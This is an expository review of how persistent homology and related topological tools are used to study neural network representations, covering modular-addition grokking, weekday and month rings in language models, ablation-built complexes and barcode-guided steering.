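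The first test used brain scans of 24 people who viewed 62 images, and tried to identify which of eight brain regions a set of responses came from, using the same regions in the other people. The best cutoffs treated the closest 40% of pairs as identical and the furthest 35% as equally different. Overall, though, cutoffs that emphasised topology did not perform significantly differently from those that emphasised geometry (p = 0.434). Keeping only the very closest neighbours did worse than either.

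The second test used ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, trained from different random starting weights. The task was to identify a layer in one copy from the layers of the others. Topology and geometry again performed about equally well when the distances had little noise. With more noise, geometry did better, which is the opposite of what one would expect if topology mainly filtered out noise.

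Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological measures should not generally replace geometric ones, although much of the detail in the distances is unnecessary for identifying a region or layer. Their measures also record which images are neighbours, which a barcode does not, so a barcode could do worse at the same task.

Topology has a clearer advantage when the hypothesis concerns shape. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of two curves that look almost the same, except that one crosses itself and the other narrowly misses. Ordinary distances between points barely distinguish the curves, but path lengths along the neighbour graph differ for many pairs of points because the crossing creates a shortcut. In contrast, topology would not reveal whether the brain represents horizontal and vertical lines more precisely than slanted ones, because the orientations would form a ring either way.

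### Curvature, density and scale

Although Betti numbers ignore bending and stretching, the lengths of bars do not. Take four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and measure distances along the surface on which they lie. The loop appears at 1 and fills when the diagonals enter:

| Surface | Loop fills | Bar length |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Flat plane | 1.41 | 0.41 |
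| Hyperbolic plane of curvature −1 | 1.37 | 0.37 |

The three loops have the same topology, so the difference in length comes entirely from curvature.

The density of points around a loop affects its birth, the scale at which its bar begins. Twelve evenly spaced points on the clock ring give a death-to-birth ratio of 3.35, while six give 1.73. The ratio removes the effect of overall size but not of density. Bobrowski and Skraba consider this an advantage. In one of their examples, a few outliers form the loop with the longest bar, while two smaller loops in dense regions have higher ratios. For activations, however, density partly reflects which inputs the researcher chose. If many prompts are about Monday and few are about Thursday, the ring could have a late birth even if the model represents all the days equally well.

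Such sensitivity can be useful. Ballester and colleagues predicted the generalization gap from averages of births and deaths, and for prediction it does not matter whether those averages reflect loops, spacing or curvature. In *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems*, Bailey (2026) argues more generally that researchers bring knowledge of the subject into the analysis when they choose a representation, and that dependence on this choice is not a weakness specific to topology. Bailey also cautions that a loop "is not yet an explanation".

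The sensitivity matters more when someone uses a bar to claim that a layer contains a ring, because the bar's length could change with the choice of prompts or the curvature of the point cloud while the ring stays the same. A sensible order of inputs along the loop, which stays the same with a new set of prompts, would be better evidence than the bar's length.

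## Whether the network uses the loops it contains

Some tasks have a built-in cycle, so researchers know what loop to look for and can test whether the network uses it. The simplest is modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. There are only p² possible inputs, so researchers can change parts of the network while it runs and check the effect on every answer.

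### A loop that forms as the network generalises

A network that trains on some of these pairs often memorises them first. Its accuracy on the other pairs stays low for thousands of training steps and then climbs to nearly 100%, a delay known as grokking. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) computed barcodes throughout this process in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*. The vertices are the p numbers, each placed at its embedding, the vector of 128 values that the network learns for it and passes to the later layers.

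In a transformer with p = 197, the longest H1 bar stayed at about 0.08 while the network memorised, then rose sharply as it generalised and settled between 0.20 and 0.25. The rise came at around 15,000 to 20,000 steps with 30% of the pairs available for training, and at around 35,000 to 45,000 with 20%, so the bar followed generalisation and not just the length of training. In a network without attention, the bar rose in the same way, to between 0.29 and 0.35.

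As a control, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformer still generalised, and the rank correlation between test accuracy and the length of the longest bar in the embeddings was between 0.69 and 0.80. With 20% or more shuffled, it memorised the data but did not generalise within 60,000 steps, and the correlation fell to 0.08. A low correlation is expected when accuracy hardly changes, but the bars also stopped growing, so memorising the training data is not enough to produce the loop.

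The order of events is weaker evidence that the network uses the loop. In the transformer, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps (two checkpoints) before the barcode did, while in the network without attention the two changed together. A ring may need to become quite clean before it produces a long bar, so the delay does not prove that the transformer generalised without a ring. But it does not support the idea that a finished loop causes the jump in accuracy.

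The bars are also short for a ring. A clean circle of 197 points with radius 1 would have a loop from 0.03 to 1.73. The scale of the cloud affects this comparison, but the bars are probably also short because networks often learn several rings at once. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found three main rings in a network with p = 59, on which the numbers 0 and 1 were 17, 3 and 44 places apart. Nearest neighbours on a single ring of 59 points with radius 1 are 0.11 apart. If the three rings have equal size and the combined cloud has radius 1, the smallest distance between any two numbers is 0.84, because numbers that are close on one ring are far apart on another. Loops in the combined cloud therefore start at a larger distance, which shortens their bars.

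Fourier analysis distinguishes such rings by their step size, which a barcode cannot do. Tang and colleagues also ran a Fourier analysis and found that the embeddings came to depend on a few frequencies during grokking.

On the MNIST digits, the longest bar grew slowly and noisily, and no single loop stood out. Total H1 persistence peaked early and then declined. The ten digit classes have no cyclic order, so this result would be expected if the loop in modular addition comes from the cycle in the task. Tang and colleagues say their barcodes summarize geometry but do not explain the mechanism.

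### Circle, disc or torus

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what a network does with such a ring. Suppose each number a has an angle θₐ = 2πka/p, where k sets the step size, and the embedding (cos θₐ, sin θₐ). They describe two ways to continue. In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings to obtain the point at angle θₐ + θ_b, which again lies on the circle. In the "pizza" algorithm, it only adds the two vectors:

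Eₐ + E_b = 2 cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2))

These sums fill a disc. Their direction gives half the required angle, possibly reversed, and doubling the angle removes that ambiguity. The weakness of the method is that opposite numbers cancel. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 add up to the centre of the disc, and so do 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a candidate answer c:

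clock score = cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

pizza score = |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

In a network with fixed, equal attention weights, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that this network uses the pizza algorithm, while a similar network with learned attention uses the clock algorithm.

They also tested whether the rings matter by deleting everything else from the embeddings. The fixed-attention network answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one ring and 91.4% with three. The network with learned attention needed only three rings to answer all of them. This is strong evidence that the planes containing the rings carry the information the networks need. The test cannot show which algorithm a network uses, though, because the clock and pizza algorithms start from the same ring.

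Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, therefore looked one stage later, at the first layer of neurons after the embeddings. They grouped neurons by frequency, which separates the overlapping rings, and used each of the 59² = 3,481 input pairs as a point. The possible accounts predict different Betti numbers:

| What the layer contains | Shape | (β₀, β₁, β₂) |
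|---|---|---|
| The angle of the sum (clock) | Circle | (1, 1, 0) |
| The sum of the two vectors (pizza) | Disc | (1, 0, 0) |
| Both angles, kept separate | Torus | (1, 2, 1) |

The mathematics explains when a disc or a torus should appear. Before the activation function, a typical neuron in this layer computes cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), with its own phases φ and ψ. If φ = ψ, this equals

cos φ × (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ × (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

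All the neurons in the group then depend on the same two quantities, the coordinates of the disc. If the two phases vary independently, the group depends on four quantities, cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b, which describe a torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 100 networks of each type and depth. Most networks formed a disc in the first layer, whether their attention was fixed or learned. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus. Later layers usually contained a circle or a disc. They conclude that the supposed clock and pizza networks share one representation, and that the clock's circle does not arise naturally at this stage. They also downloaded one of the original clock networks and found a disc in it.

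This is a good use of Betti numbers, because rival explanations predicted different ones. Betti numbers alone could not have settled the matter, since any connected shape without holes has the same ones as a disc. The identification also rests on the formula and on PCA, in which two components explained over 99% of the variance in the disc networks. Persistent homology also reported discs in the final outputs, but it had missed a small hole in every case that the researchers checked by hand. The two kinds of network still differ on a measure of how symmetrically they treat a and b, although the values overlap.

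The calculation in these networks starts and ends with a ring but passes through a disc, which has no hole. The networks can therefore get the right answer without preserving the loop from layer to layer.

### The weekday ring in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found rings of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, although these models learn from ordinary text rather than a task designed around a cycle. They linked sparse autoencoder features with similar directions, took each connected component as a cluster, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted them with PCA. A ring tends to produce such a cluster because training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, so it learns many directions spread around the ring's plane instead of two that it must combine.

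They also defined a feature as needing more than one dimension if no rotation can split it into two independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature made of latitude and longitude would fail this test if the two varied independently. Points on a ring pass it because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

To find out whether the models use these rings, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for sums such as "two days after Monday" and moved the activation along the ring. They report that the answer changed predictably. They also found that phrases such as "early morning" and "late evening" shift a weekday slightly towards the previous or the next day, and suggested that the ring represents continuous time.

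Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, added evidence that the model's behaviour changes smoothly. In layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer to get one point for each day of the week, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven points. When they steered the activation along the curve in small steps, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Steering in a straight line across the ring made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also correlated with distances between the model's output probabilities at 0.99, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

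### How word statistics produce a ring

A ring can form without any calendar arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the ring from how often words occur near each other. January and February appear together more often than chance, by about the same margin as November and December. If this holds for every pair, the co-occurrence of months i and j, corrected for how common each word is, depends only on the gap between them and can be written C(i − j).

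Simple word embedding models such as word2vec learn the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these values. For a matrix of this form, the eigenvectors are waves. For any whole number k,

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12)

because C is the same in both directions round the year. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue λₖ. Month j therefore receives a pair of coordinates proportional to

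√λₖ cos(2πkj/12) and √λₖ sin(2πkj/12)

Each pair places the months on a circle. If co-occurrence decreases smoothly as the gap between months grows, λ₁ is the largest, so the main pattern goes round the circle once per year. Faster waves add oscillations in other dimensions, but the curve is still a single closed loop.

Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out May, which is also a verb). Other words also carry information about the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Adding back a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but adding back the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

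In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) confirmed the circle on a separate sample of Wikipedia text. The predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and shuffling the month labels lowered it to 0.35. They also extended the theory to other symmetries, including that of the sphere, which the names of stars and other celestial objects should form if their co-occurrence depends on how far apart they are in the sky.

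The proofs apply to word embeddings, but the rings in language models look similar. A word embedding is a list of vectors with no later layers to process them, yet it still contains the ring. The training text would therefore lead us to expect the same ring in a language model whether or not the model calculates with it, so the ring's presence is weaker evidence that the model uses it.

### Adding months without going round the year

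In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than starting at August on the ring and rotating by half a turn.

Their main tool is patching, which copies part of the activation from one run of the model into another. For each quantity, such as the starting month, they searched for a small subspace where patching changes the answer as if the quantity had changed. At the last token of the question, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with over 95% success until just before the block of neurons in layer 18. After that block, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points and they could swap the answer instead, so the addition must happen in that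 block.

To test whether the result is an ordinary number, they patched it into an unrelated addition problem. When the result came from a question about six months from August, the model answered 14. Across month questions, it gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Numbers such as 3 and 15 remained distinct even though both mean March. This is the most informative result, because 3 and 15 occupy the same point on a calendar ring, so position on the ring alone could not distinguish them.

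Patching also worked in the other direction. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question tended to make the model answer February. On month questions, patching succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

The model's errors also suggest that it does not compute the answer by rotation. It did worst on questions that cross the end of the cycle, such as two months after December, but a rotation would make that step no harder than any other. When the model answered wrongly, as it did for twenty months after October, the patched number was still the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the errors often came from converting the sum back to a month.

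Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block. Suppressing these neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while suppressing all the others in the block reduced it only to 86%. The same 28 neurons also help add months, weekdays and hours.

The model still uses circles for the addition. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The sums 4 and 14 share a position in the plane for period 10, whereas 2 and 14 share one on the month ring. Steering these circles changed the answers on calendar questions, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the activation also contribute. A barcode from layer 18 might therefore contain a loop that the calculation uses, but someone expecting the calendar could easily mislabel it.

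Probes found the calendar ring elsewhere, at the token for the starting month or weekday, throughout the model. At the last token, they reliably found a ring of answers only from about layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

These results come from one model and one type of question. They do not cover subtraction or show how the model converts 14 to February.

### Seven states or a continuous ring

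Points between the days on the weekday ring might still represent something, even if the network does not follow the ring when it adds. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and repeated part of the work on Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered at the weekday token in layer 2 instead of at the end of the question in layer 28.

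Equal steps along the curve then had very unequal effects. The output hardly changed near a weekday and changed quickly between two of them. Steering in layer 28 was smooth, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. That layer is so close to the output that moving between two days shifts the scores of their names almost directly, and the probabilities change gradually whether or not the model ever produces the points in between. After early steering, the later layers can still push the activation towards one day or the other.

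Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change in layer 2 affects layer 28. In Llama, changes along the ring had a 3.7 times larger effect between days than at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The insensitive regions extended inwards and outwards from each day, like spokes. Averaged over all directions, the ratio was only 1.12 in Llama and close to 1 in GPT-2 XL. Earlier work suggests that models are least sensitive near naturally occurring activations, but Gupta and colleagues caution that the reason is not well understood.

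Their more direct test was to look for inputs that fall between the days, such as times of day. Adjacent weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so if the ring were a continuous week, a time near midnight should move a day by about 26 degrees. In sentences such as "It was 11 pm on Monday", the largest shift was 6.3 degrees. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

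Gupta and colleagues also asked the model for the hour of an event while steering the weekday up to halfway to its neighbour. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same size in a different direction, computed from the difference between early and late times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model thus represents time of day mostly outside the plane of the ring.

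Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre of the ring as the two days became more equally likely, but stayed close to the direction of one day or the other. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two clear groups, with few in the gap between them, where the average of the two groups would lie.

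Finally, they collected 49,678 excerpts from web text that ended in a weekday. The raw activations were widely scattered. To find out why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the seven weekdays in turn and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. This removed any shift that the preceding text caused equally for all seven days. The activations then formed seven groups with largely unoccupied gaps between them, at nearly the same angles in every context.

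Weekdays are a favourable case for finding separate states, since there are only seven and there is no word for a day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues note that a continuous concept such as colour could give a different result.

### What a barcode could have shown

Neighbouring points among seven equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 are 0.87 apart, so the loop appears at that distance. It fills when three points form a triangle around the centre. The gaps between these three points add up to seven steps, so at least one gap is three steps or more. Points three steps apart are 1.95 apart, so the loop fills at 1.95. On a dense circle, as on the clock ring, it fills at 1.73.

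| Points on a circle of radius 1 | Finite H0 bars | H1 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 7, equally spaced | 6 of length 0.87 | 0.87 to 1.95 |
| 2,100, equally spaced | 2,099 of length 0.003 | 0.003 to 1.73 |
| 2,100, in seven tight groups of 300 | 2,093 very short, 6 near 0.87 | About 0.87 to 1.95 |

A long H1 bar therefore does not establish a continuous ring, because seven separate states also produce one. Their bar has a length of 1.08 and lasts to a larger distance than the bar of the dense circle. The two cases differ in when the loop appears and in their H0 bars. If 2,100 sentences about weekdays formed a continuum, the loop would appear at a very small distance. If they formed seven tight groups, it would appear only at the distance where the groups join, and six H0 bars would last until then.

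Averaging the activations for each day first loses this information, because the cloud then has seven points in either case and gives the same barcode. Rings fitted through averages, like those of Wurgaft and colleagues, have the same limitation because the curve between the points comes from the fitting method.

In the full cloud of activations from the web text, those for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius. If the scatter were Gaussian and equal in all directions, the density at the ring's centre would be about half that at a day's position, and the barcode would show no long loop. Subtracting the effect of the context reduced the scatter to 0.23. The centre would then be empty, but the middle of each gap would still have about 5% of the density at a day's position. With thousands of points, a few would fall in the gaps, connect neighbouring days and shorten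 the six long H0 bars. Counting the activations at each angle would reveal the seven groups more reliably than the barcode.

Even a perfect barcode would describe only where the activations lie. It could not have shown the steps in the model's response, because those steps depend on what the later layers do with each position.

### Existence, meaning and use

The claims that a loop exists, that it matches a concept, and that the network uses it in its computation are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

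| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Modular addition | Weekdays and months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop exists | A bar longer than a null model produces, or a ring in a fitted plane | Yes, after grokking | Yes, as a ring of separate positions |
| It matches a concept | The right order along the loop, and predictable answers when an activation moves to another position | Yes, once each frequency is separated | Yes, in calendar order |
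| The computation runs along it | Intermediate results that lie on the loop, and errors when the loop is disrupted | The ring's plane is needed, but the first layer forms a disc or torus | Not for addition in Llama 3.1 8B |

The interventions by Engels and colleagues belong mainly in the second row. Suppose a researcher moves the activation for August to the position of October in the question about six months later. The model would answer April whether it rotates round the ring or converts October to 10, adds 6 and converts 16 back to a month. The experiment shows causally that later layers read the month from the ring, but it does not distinguish rotation from ordinary addition, whereas patching the intermediate result does. The studies also used different models. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so a rotation in Mistral remains possible.

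Wurgaft and colleagues did their smooth steering near the output end of the calculation, on activations in layer 28, ten layers after the sum. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of question to trace the change between the two ends. Steering the weekday in the question produced the intended answer about 70% of the time until layer 14 and had stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the answer position did not work until layer 18, but reached 83% by layer 31. Llama 3.1 8B thus uses one calendar ring for the weekday in the question and another, near the output, for the answer, with decimal addition in between.

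Neither ring needs to be closed for this to work. The model has to distinguish twelve months at the start and select one at the end, and it could do both if the months lay along an arc with a gap between December and January. The hole that persistent homology detects would then disappear, but the calculation in layer 18 could stay the same.

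## Complexes built by intervention, and steering and training by topology

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) builds its complex out of interventions, whereas researchers studying the weekday ring found a loop first and then intervened on it. The vertices are a network's hidden neurons. A group of neurons forms a directed simplex if jointly suppressing all but the last one changes the last one's activation.

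### Suppressing neurons by moving the input

Setting a neuron to zero directly can produce a combination of activations that no input would ever cause. Bleher instead changes the input until the neuron switches off, so every state along the way is one that the network can reach. For a group P of neurons and a possible target q, the procedure is:

1. Move an input so that the active neurons in P fall at equal rates, or as nearly so as possible. Many movements may do this, and the method takes the smallest.
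2. Track s, the share of P's total activation that has gone. It rises from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat this for 128 inputs and test whether the typical change in q exceeds a small margin, usually 1% of q's standard deviation over those inputs.
4. Admit the simplex, with the neurons of P in some order followed by q, if the change passes the test at s = 1 and all the simplex's faces are already in the complex.
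5. Label the simplex with the smallest s from which the change stays significant up to full suppression. If one of its faces has a higher label, use that instead.

The labels define a filtration, in which low values mark neurons that respond almost at once.

The test networks sort points of the plane by quadrant. Bleher set the weights of the simplest one by hand, so its computation is known exactly. Its first layer has the neurons R, L, U and D (right, left, up and down), which output x, −x, y and −y when these are positive and zero otherwise. Its second layer has one neuron per quadrant. In the upper right quadrant, the neuron RU outputs x + y, while its neighbour LU outputs y − 1.25x if that is positive.

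At the point (2, 2), R and U each output 2, RU outputs 4 and LU outputs 0. Suppressing R moves the point left to (0, 2). RU falls from 4 to 2, which gives the edge R→RU. LU starts to rise when x drops below 1.6, at s = 0.2, which gives the edge R→LU. Over all the inputs that Bleher used for this quadrant, R→RU enters below 0.01 and R→LU enters at 0.17.

Some edges run against the direction of the network. Suppressing RU moves the point diagonally towards (0, 0), so R and U fall too. The complex therefore contains RU→R and RU→U, although the network has no such connections. An edge shows only that switching off one neuron by the shortest route also changes the other, not that the first drives the second.

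The complex for each quadrant has ten edges and four triangles. All four complexes are the same after relabelling the neurons, as the symmetry of the design requires.

### Joint suppression and correlation cliques

The triangle (R, RU, LU) means that suppressing R and RU together changes LU. But the joint suppression moves the points to the left, just as suppressing R alone does, so the triangle adds little to the edge R→LU. The other triangles are similar. Bleher points out that the test is only for whether joint suppression has an effect, and doesn't compare that effect with those of the individual neurons. A triangle is therefore not yet evidence that a group of neurons has an effect beyond those of its individual members.

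The complex also misses that RU requires both R and U, the combination the network was designed around. Suppressing R leaves y unchanged and suppressing U leaves x unchanged, so R and U share no edge. The triangle (R, U, RU) therefore lacks a face, so the procedure never tests it. Comparing joint with single effects might not help on these inputs either. At (2, 2), suppressing R or U alone lowers RU by 2, and suppressing both lowers it by 4, the sum of the separate effects.

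Building cliques from correlations gives a different result for the same three neurons. Bleher keeps only points that the network clearly assigns to the quadrant, and these lie near the diagonal, where x and y rise together. The correlation between R and U is then about 0.77, and each has a correlation of about 0.94 with RU. The clique complex fills their triangle at a dissimilarity of 0.23. If the points covered the whole quadrant evenly, R and U would be uncorrelated and the triangle would enter only at 1, even with the same weights.

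The clique complex includes the triangle whenever its three pairs are connected, which can occur wherever the inputs happen to make the neurons vary together. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025) notes that it can also miss information that exists only in the joint distribution. Suppression tests the group directly, but Bleher's rule about faces still makes each group depend on its pairs, as the missing triangle shows.

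The choice of inputs matters for the ablation complex too. With 128 random points from all four quadrants, the complex of this network has no edges. The statistical test can detect a large effect only if it occurs on more than about 29% of the inputs, and each quadrant contains only about 25% of them.

### Trained and untrained networks

Bleher also trained two networks on the task, one with four neurons in its first hidden layer and one with three. Both classified more than 99% of points correctly. As a control, Bleher built complexes for three randomly initialised networks of each size, using the same inputs as for the trained one. The table gives the number of simplices in each complex, including the seven or eight vertices.

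| First layer | Quadrant | Handcrafted | Trained | Untrained (three networks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 neurons | Upper right | 22 | 24 | 48, 100, 10 |
| 4 neurons | Upper left | 22 | 220 | 370, 419, 8 |
| 4 neurons | Lower left | 22 | 132 | 62, 38, 20 |
| 4 neurons | Lower right | 22 | 38 | 10, 27, 58 |
| 3 neurons | Upper right | 13 | 365 | 15, 10, 11 |
| 3 neurons | Upper left | 17 | 346 | 327, 10, 11 |
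| 3 neurons | Lower left | 13 | 87 | 30, 10, 7 |
| 3 neurons | Lower right | 23 | 32 | 19, 23, 19 |

Bleher concludes that neither the size nor the dimension of a complex shows that a structure was learned. The trained complexes contain up to 365 simplices and groups of up to five neurons, while the handcrafted ones have at most 23 simplices and no group larger than three. But for the wider network, five of the twelve untrained complexes (last column) are larger than their trained counterparts. For the narrower network, all twelve are smaller, one of them only slightly. Three untrained complexes also contain groups of five.

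The plane has only two coordinates, which probably explains much of this. Suppressing one neuron moves the point, which changes almost every other active neuron unless it responds to a direction perpendicular to the first neuron's. The handcrafted network has perpendicular neurons, but random weights rarely produce them.

The counts are also higher than the number of groups, because each ordering of the same neurons is a separate simplex. Five neurons that all affect one another can give 5! = 120 five-neuron simplices, and about 325 simplices in total. The two largest trained complexes each have 120 five-neuron simplices, so most of their 365 and 346 simplices may come from a single group of five.

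The content of a complex may be more useful than its size. Bleher took points near the border between two quadrants and compared their complex with the complex of each of the four quadrants. In both handcrafted networks, the two closest complexes always belonged to the quadrants on either side of the border. In each trained network, this held for three of the four borders.

In a second handcrafted network, neurons with several roles belonged to fewer maximal simplices than a neuron with one role, although it had also been hoped that they would belong to many. The six neurons that mix both coordinates belonged to between two and seven each, while the one that represents a single quadrant belonged to 14.

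### Agreement with circuit discovery

Circuit-discovery methods look for the connections that a network's output depends on. Some replace the signal on one connection with its value for a different input and measure the effect on the output. Others estimate that effect from gradients. Bleher applied four such methods to the eight complexes of the handcrafted networks, for 32 comparisons.

Between a third and a half of the edges in each complex follow an actual connection, and only these can appear in a circuit. In 26 of the 32 comparisons, the circuit included all of them. A random choice of the same number of connections would include them all with a probability between 0.002 and 0.12. The suppression test thus finds connections that also matter by other standards, at least in networks this simple. The comparison does not test the triangles, which have no counterpart in a circuit.

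The circuits also contained 103 connections that the complexes lacked across the 32 comparisons. Of these, 68 started at a neuron that was inactive on every input used. The complex cannot have an edge from such a neuron because there is no activity to suppress, even if the neuron's inactivity keeps the answer correct.

### From eight neurons to a language model

Building the complex for one of the handcrafted networks takes about a minute on one processor. For a network with N neurons, the number of candidate simplices of dimension k grows as Nᵏ⁺¹. A single block of Llama 3.1 8B has about 14,000 neurons, which gives 196 million possible edges and 2.7 trillion possible triangles.

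The number of suppressions grows more slowly, because the same suppressed path can be used for every possible target. Testing all the edges would take 14,000 suppressions for each input, or about 1.8 million for 128 inputs. Testing triangles could take one suppression for each pair of neurons on each input, or more than 12 billion for all 128 inputs. The rule about faces would remove many of these, but only if the neurons share few edges.

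Text raises a different problem because one word can't be changed gradually into another. A researcher could change the token embeddings gradually instead, but most of the resulting inputs would not correspond to any text. Many language models also use neurons that can output negative values, so an output of zero no longer means that a neuron is off.

Bleher suggests testing only neurons in neighbouring layers or in a circuit that another method has found. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified for addition would be a manageable example, with 19,656 possible directed triangles. The neurons' role is partly known, so one could check whether the complex reflects it. A triangle could count as evidence of a group effect only if the test also compared the effect of suppressing neurons jointly with the effect of suppressing each one alone.

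### Choosing steering examples by barcode

Barcodes can also help decide how to change a model's behaviour. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use them to make language models ask for clarification when a question is ill-posed, such as one that is ambiguous or omits a necessary detail. When asked when India conducted its nuclear test at Pokhran, Llama 3.1 8B gave a date in 1974. After steering, it replied that there had been several tests and asked which one the user meant.

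The vertices are the tokens of the question, placed at their activation vectors in one layer after PCA. Seven numbers summarise the barcode, three for H0 and four for H1. The H0 numbers are the average bar length, the entropy, and the share of total length in the five longest bars. The H1 numbers are the total and longest bar lengths relative to the point cloud's diameter, the entropy, and whether there is any loop.

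The researchers divide ill-posed training questions into those that the model handled with a clarification or caveat and those that it simply answered. For a new question, they find the 5, 20 or 50 questions in each group whose seven numbers are most similar. They average the activations for each set, subtract the second average from the first, and add a multiple of the difference while the model reads the question and writes its answer. They use the barcode to select the examples, but the steering vector is an ordinary difference of averages, and they do not try to create or remove a loop.

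They tested this on ill-posed questions that the model had previously answered without any caveat. The baseline, AEN, steers in one fixed direction using seven neurons that predict ambiguity. GPT-4.1 judged whether each response acknowledged the problem:

| Model and dataset | *TIPS* | AEN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AmbigQA | 76.2% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLAMBER | 57.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, AmbigQA | 35.0% | 3.0% |
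| Qwen3.5 9B, CLAMBER | 36.4% | 23.5% |

The average rises from 27.4% to 51.2%, but the two methods differ in more than their use of topology. AEN restricts its vector to seven neurons, while *TIPS* can change the whole activation vector. AEN also uses the same direction for every question and derives it by PCA rather than from a difference of averages. Jiang and colleagues do not report results for examples chosen at random or by similar activations, so their results don't establish that the barcodes caused the gain. The test also doesn't measure how often steering makes a model ask for clarification when a question is already clear.

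The same seven numbers also served to classify questions, and here it is possible to separate H0 from H1. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the classes, for eight models:

| Dataset | H0 only | H1 only | Both | AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, clear or ambiguous | 78.6 | 66.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| CLAMBER, nine types | 36.5 | 25.3 | 39.4 | 36.6 |

Loops add about three points on CLAMBER, with gains in all eight models, but nothing on AmbigQA. Most of the performance comes from H0, which reflects the spacing of the tokens.

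Question length may account for part of it. If all the H0 bars of a question with T tokens were equal, the five longest would make up 5/(T − 1) of the total, which is 50% for 11 tokens and 25% for 21. AmbigQA pairs each ambiguous question with a clearer version, and adding the missing details usually makes a question longer. The barcode scores on this dataset are also nearly the same for all eight models, between 78.0 and 79.3, while AEN's range from 66.5 to 83.6. One would expect such uniformity if the barcodes mainly reflected the wording, which is the same for every model. A classifier given only the token count would be an easy check, comparable to the geometric controls in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*.

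### Choosing a steering layer

*TopoSteer* uses H0 to decide which layers to steer. It starts from about 700 pairs of responses, in which one response fits a desired persona and the other does not, and takes the difference between their activations in each layer. The usual steering vector is the average of these differences. *TopoSteer* rescales the activations to make layers comparable, treats each layer's differences as a point cloud, and chooses the layers whose clouds have the greatest total H0 persistence.

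This total is the length of a minimum spanning tree, so it measures how widely the differences spread. It does not change if every difference shifts by the same amount, and it doubles if every difference doubles.

The main comparison is with LayerNavigator, which selects layers based on how easy the two kinds of response are to separate and how closely the differences point the same way. Across five models and budgets of one to three layers, a variant of *TopoSteer* that first scales every difference to length 1 did better in 10 of 15 cases, worse in four and equally well in one. The basic version did better in seven cases and worse in seven. The theory behind the method emphasises how much the differences vary in size as well as direction, so it doesn't easily explain why the variant that discards their size did better.

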